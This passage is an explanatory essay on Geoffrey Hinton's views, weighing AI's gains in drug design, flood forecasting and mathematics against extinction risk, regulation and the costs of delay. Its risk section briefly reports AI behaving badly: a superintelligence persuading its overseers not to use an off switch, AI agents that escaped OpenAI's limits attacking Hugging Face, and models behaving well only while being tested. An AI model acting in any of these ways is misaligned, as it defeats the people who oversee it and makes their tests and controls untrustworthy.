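Hinton expects AI to help design new drugs and to help people understand basic science. He told Thompson that much scientific data, such as genomes, is unlike the sights and sounds that people evolved to deal with, so AI should be much better at finding patterns in it. Drug development shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. AI now helps at every step, though not equally:

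1. **Choosing a target.** A target is usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Software ranks candidates by combining genetic data, measurements from diseased tissue and published research.
2. **Finding its shape.** AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how other molecules may attach to it.
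3. **Designing a molecule.** Generative models propose molecules that should fit the target. Other models estimate whether each one will dissolve, reach the right organ or poison the liver.
4. **Laboratory tests.** Chemists make the most promising molecules and test them in cells and animals. The results help the models propose better ones.
5. **Human trials.** Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and first signs of benefit, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or existing treatment in many more patients. AI can help find suitable patients, but they still have to take the drug and doctors still have to wait.

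Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a clear example of AI drug design. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within several years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, making fewer than 80 molecules. It announced the candidate in early 2021, but the phase 2a trial results did not appear until June 2025.

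In that trial, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after a full breath than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The difference is encouraging because lung capacity normally falls in this disease. But the groups were small, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems and diarrhoea. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether rentosertib helps patients live longer.

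Another molecule, zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software that combines machine learning and physical simulation. Takeda, which now owns the drug, reported in December 2025 that it had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials. Psoriasis is a favourable case for testing a drug because doctors can see within months whether the skin has cleared.

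Better computing cannot remove most of the waiting in clinical trials. A slow disease takes time to get worse, and rare side effects appear only when many people take a drug. If a side effect harms 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of at least one case. Suppose a drug would normally need four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. Doing the laboratory work four times as fast would shorten the total by a quarter, from twelve years to nine.

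AI could save more time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is roughly normal, although the sample was small. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but there was less evidence that it had improved at the harder task of picking targets that matter in the disease. Almost all of these tools are narrow AI, although general language models can help researchers search the literature.

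### Solar materials, floods and earthquakes

Hinton's other early examples, from his 2023 PBS interview, have fared very differently. Flood forecasting is the clearest success. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) tested a Google model on rivers that have no measuring stations. The model's forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates. Google already publishes such forecasts for many countries. How many lives they save depends on whether warnings reach people who can get to safety.

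AI has sped up the search for solar panel materials. Wu and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to choose molecules that carry electric charge through perovskite cells, which are newer and potentially cheaper than silicon cells. Their best cell turned 26.2% of the light's energy into electricity. That is a strong laboratory result, but commercial panels must also withstand decades of heat and moisture, which has been difficult to achieve with perovskites.

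Nobody can yet reliably predict the time, place and size of a large earthquake. AI is very useful for finding small tremors in recordings, but only after they have happened. In a seven-month test in China, a system from the University of Texas at Austin correctly forecast 14 earthquakes a week ahead. It missed one and raised eight false alarms, and its successful forecasts were accurate only to within about 200 miles, so a city could hardly rely on it to decide when to evacuate.

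The flood, solar and earthquake systems are all narrow AI. When Thompson suggested that the field put too much effort into human-like general AI and too little into specific scientific tools, Hinton replied that Thompson "may well be right".

### Mathematics and Hinton's own research

General models have done far more in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 research problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on around 9% of them. No group of mathematicians could match that scale. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been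 drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a grid of numbers, even though the permanent looks very much like the determinant, which is easy to compute.

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check many proofs within minutes, without recruiting patients or waiting for materials to age. Hinton described something similar in his own field in the October interview, when he talked about going back to the wake-sleep algorithm, a way of training neural networks that he had worked on thirty years earlier. The network has one set of connections that infers the causes of what it receives and another that generates examples from those causes. In the wake phase, real data trains the generating connections. In the sleep phase, the network produces its own examples and uses them to train the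 inferring connections to recover the causes.

Hinton discussed a half-formed idea about the algorithm with GPT, OpenAI's general language model. According to Huxiu, GPT pointed out a problem, suggested an experiment and ran it on a small set of data. The results looked promising, so he asked for a larger test and had the answer within minutes. He compared the experience to having a very clever graduate student, except that a student might have taken a week. A week is about 10,000 minutes, so a ten-minute turnaround would be roughly a thousand times as fast, though only for one round of experiments and not the whole research project. Hinton still chose which old idea was worth reviving and judged what the results meant, using decades of experience that a new student would lack.

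## Weighing the benefits against the risk of losing control

Hinton weighs these benefits against a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Constantin gives this figure as the chance over the coming decades, while Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, gives it as the chance after superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence had an even chance of arriving in those decades, Ma's version would imply an overall risk of 5% to 10%.

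In September 2026 Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that experts were estimating the risk by instinct, and that the honest range ran from well above 1% to well below 99%, as Wood reports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that month that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of his predictions had been wrong. Hinton's radiology forecast gives the complaint some support. Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. An estimate this vague is reason enough not to treat the risk as negligible, but it cannot settle a close comparison with the benefits.

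The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thinks people exaggerate the threat of extinction, which distracts from useful policy. Margaret Hoover put this to Hinton in November on *Firing Line*, a PBS interview programme. According to the Chinese outlet Guancha's translation, he replied that the public should believe experts who made sacrifices to warn them, rather than people with a stake in AI companies. His reply gives a good reason to discount some reassurances, but it doesn't address Li's point about policy.

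### The bus with a 10% chance of crashing

Hinton also told the Guardian that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus". Taken literally, this is an argument against building superintelligence at all. It is hard to reconcile with his comments a week earlier on Nayeema Raza's podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. According to Huxiu, he repeated there that AI would not stop and was too valuable to reject because of the risk.

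The best reply on his behalf is that AI development will continue anyway and nobody can opt out of its effects, so people should work on making it safe. This fits most of what he says about safety. He told Hoover that people will not stay in charge of systems far more intelligent than themselves, so the main task is to make those systems care about people, as a mother cares about her baby. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports an earlier version of the idea, which Hinton called "maternal instincts". He doesn't trust an off switch because he thinks a superintelligent system could persuade whoever held the switch not to use it.

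But nobody knows how to give AI such instincts, and Hinton says there is hardly any research on it. Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026) reports his estimate that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer. That share would have to grow about fiftyfold to meet his 2023 condition that safety get roughly equal resources, so his argument for continuing does not yet justify what companies are doing.

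The reply is also weak because governments that could get companies to spend half their resources on safety could probably get them to slow down as well. Either measure would cost a company money and make it lose ground to its rivals. Someone who thinks slowing down is hopeless therefore needs to explain why getting companies to spend that much on safety is more realistic.

Hinton has also lost some of his earlier confidence that AI will turn out well. According to Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout their careers that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now says nobody knows how to keep them under control.

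### How his view of slowing changed

In early 2024 Hinton said that slowing AI was neither feasible nor the main point, but he still wanted rules against making large models open source, because people could then adapt them for harmful purposes. IT World Canada quotes him comparing open-sourcing these models to selling nuclear weapons "at Radio Shack".

Hinton sounded different in September 2026, when he backed a warning from Dario Amodei and told ABC Radio that it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knew how to control them. Amodei had published an essay on 12 September arguing that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling that growth a "warning sign". As Wood describes Amodei's plan, Anthropic would first let outside evaluators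 work inside the company. Leading companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities advance, which would require exemptions from competition law. The last step would be coordination with authoritarian governments.

On 16 September Hinton addressed a briefing for senators led by Bernie Sanders, according to KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). He told journalists afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). In an interview with the *Atlantic* the following week, he said the companies' calls for a slowdown were better than nothing but not enough, and that the government needed independent evaluators to test models.

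On Raza's podcast in October, Hinton rejected the choice between racing ahead and stopping. He gave Amodei's plan an A and Amodei's courage in proposing it an A+. He himself preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes a company prove that a drug is safe before selling it. He compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake, with taxes and incentives to make socially useful products the profitable ones.

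In November, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, described Hinton as "definitely" in the "slow it down, fast" camp. She quotes Hinton asking whether it was better to join a company like Anthropic, in the hope that a more careful company would get there first, or to try to slow everything down. He was unconvinced by the argument that Anthropic must carry on in case China wins.

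Hinton has therefore changed his mind more about feasibility than about the main point, which for him is still how to make AI benevolent. One likely reason is that company leaders began asking for limits. Ma reports that OpenAI and SpaceX backed Anthropic's call, whereas in 2024 Hinton had thought profit would defeat any such attempt. He also expects superintelligence sooner, which makes extra time more valuable. He told Hoover he had once thought it was 10 or 20 years away, but that people inside the large companies now fear it will come within a few years.

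The steering wheel comparison understates how much Hinton's proposal would slow AI down. Drug approval delays every drug and blocks those that fail. A similar rule for AI would keep a superintelligent system off the market until somebody could show that it was safe. That comes close to the prohibition called for in the statement he signed in October 2025, at least for selling such a system.

A rule that applied only to sales might not prevent anyone from building an AI system, which is a serious gap. Hinton told Raza that a stored model does nothing by itself and that the danger begins when a company runs it, even just to test it. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and such a rule would not have stopped them. Hinton also worries that AI systems will learn to behave well only while people are testing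 them, which would make trials less reliable for AI than for drugs. The open letter he signed in October 2026 comes closer to addressing the problem, because it calls for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record when containment fails.

### Getting the benefits without superintelligence

If narrow AI can deliver most of AI's benefits, those benefits are not a reason to risk superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He proposes legal limits on computing power to keep companies from building such systems while they continue to develop tools that people can control. The 2025 statement against superintelligence rests on a similar hope that people can have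 most of the benefits without it. Gains in breast screening, protein structure prediction and flood forecasting support this hope, since they came from narrow systems.

Defenders of continued development can reply that general models now produce many of the gains. The AI family doctor and the recent results in mathematics both depend on them. Ma adds that Anthropic's general model, Claude, helped discover an enzyme system with properties like those of CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. This discovery is not a treatment, but narrow AI alone would clearly not produce many of the gains.

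This reply is a good argument against allowing only narrow AI, but a much weaker one against prohibiting superintelligence, because all of these gains came from systems that fall short of superintelligence. Hospitals and schools are also far from using existing models well, as the trials of Khanmigo and of doctors using AI suggest.

It is hard to draw a line between beneficial and dangerous uses of AI, because a model that can do research in biology can probably help to design its successor. Hinton told Hoover that AI was already better at mathematics than almost all mathematicians. In September he co-signed the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Huxiu, the paper describes how AI that speeds up AI research could set off a feedback loop, though it calls the evidence preliminary and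 says that shortages of computing power or data might slow the loop down. A workable rule may therefore have to restrict the use of AI to build more capable AI, even if the same model is useful in medicine.

### What a year's delay would cost

People who might have lived will die while others wait for safer AI. A simple sum shows how much safety a delay has to buy in return. Suppose a year's delay costs *L* lives that AI would otherwise have saved, and *N* people are alive. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

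Δ*p* = *L* / *N*

As an illustration, with 8.2 billion people alive now:

- If the delay costs 1 million lives, it must lower the risk by about 0.012 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.988%.
- If it costs 60 million lives, roughly the number of people who die each year from all causes, it must lower the risk by about 0.73 points, from 10% to 9.27%.

Saving one million lives a year would be a very good result for better diagnosis and faster drug design. To save 60 million a year, AI would have to end nearly all disease and ageing at once. The calculation counts only people alive today. Including later generations would make the loss from extinction much larger and the break-even point much lower.

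The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the opposing case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He also counts only people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. This directly challenges the bus remark, because a healthy traveller loses little by refusing the bus, while everyone alive will die anyway, most of them within decades.

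Some rough numbers show the strength of his argument. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, which is about how long they would live if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises the average person's expected lifespan as long as

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

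which holds for any risk below about 97%. Much smaller gains would be enough at Hinton's figures. To offset a 10% risk, superintelligence would need to add about four and a half years to the average remaining life, and to offset 20% it would need to add ten.

This is a stronger argument for accepting the risk than any Hinton has given. But it compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and few people who want to slow down propose a permanent stop. A one-year delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points, even if lives would last 1,400 years, because the people who die waiting and the people who would die in an extinction lose the same long future. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore justify a one-year pause. A ten-year delay would have to remove about seven of the ten points, which is much harder.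 Bostrom often favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence would end most deaths soon after it arrived. If it would save only a million lives a year, a ten-year delay would need to lower the risk by just 0.12 percentage points to be worthwhile. The slow pace of human trials is a reason to doubt the larger figure, at least for the first few years. Also, a surgeon operates on one patient, who has consented, whereas a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk for everybody.

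### Restraint that worked and restraint that failed

The sums depend on a delay lowering the risk, which it may not do if only the most careful companies wait. Hinton's forecast that AI development will not stop is relevant to whether a delay would work, but as with fossil fuels, it doesn't show that continuing is good. His doubts about Anthropic's China argument suggest that he sees the difference between predicting that development will continue and justifying it.

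The forecast is also less secure than it sounds, because governments and scientists have restrained other technologies. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on precautions, and the work resumed under safety rules. By 1982 patients could get human insulin made by engineered bacteria, so the pause did not stop medicine from using the technology. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they later phased out most of these chemicals. Many countries also ban cloning to produce a child.

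Other cases support Hinton's position. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. States had less reason to break the bans on ozone-damaging chemicals and human cloning, because manufacturers could replace the chemicals and human cloning had no military use. Advanced AI offers both profit and military advantage, so states have much more reason to cheat. However, training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a biological laboratory.

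These precedents make a short, supervised slowdown more plausible than a permanent stop, and so does Hinton's own change of mind. According to TechRadar, he also thinks governments may not regulate AI properly until there is a serious incident. He may be right, but waiting for one is a poor plan if the first is a loss of control, because, as he told the Guardian, "you don't get a second chance".

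### Who gets the gains

Hinton expects many of the economic gains to go to people who are already rich. He told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that employers would use AI to replace workers, and that it would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". He blamed capitalism for this, not AI. In his 2026 Geneva speech he said that no amount of retraining would save call-centre jobs, and that superintelligent AI could do any intellectual job more cheaply than a person. He doubts a universal basic income would solve the problem either, because people also get dignity from work.

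This weakens any argument that only adds up the benefits. A call-centre worker who loses her job and can't afford better health care runs the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company. A large total gain doesn't show that the risk is fair to her, or that she would accept it.

Medicine is Hinton's best argument against stopping AI. He said in June 2025 that if AI made doctors five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price, and that there was almost no limit to how much people wanted. But patients would benefit only if hospitals and insurers passed on the savings instead of keeping them as profit. In education, too, AI could help students widely or mainly help wealthy ones, since ordinary schools can afford Khanmigo but few families can afford Alpha's main campuses. Stopping AI would not make poor people richer, and it could keep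 useful tools from places like the Nairobi clinics, where doctors are scarce.

Who benefits from AI is partly a political choice, which is why Hinton includes taxes and incentives in his idea of steering. But he told Hoover that American AI is essentially unregulated and that the federal government has proposed letting the companies regulate themselves. Cheap tutors and better clinics are a good reason to keep developing tools that poor people can use, but a much weaker reason to make those people share the risk of superintelligence when nobody has promised them a share of its profits.
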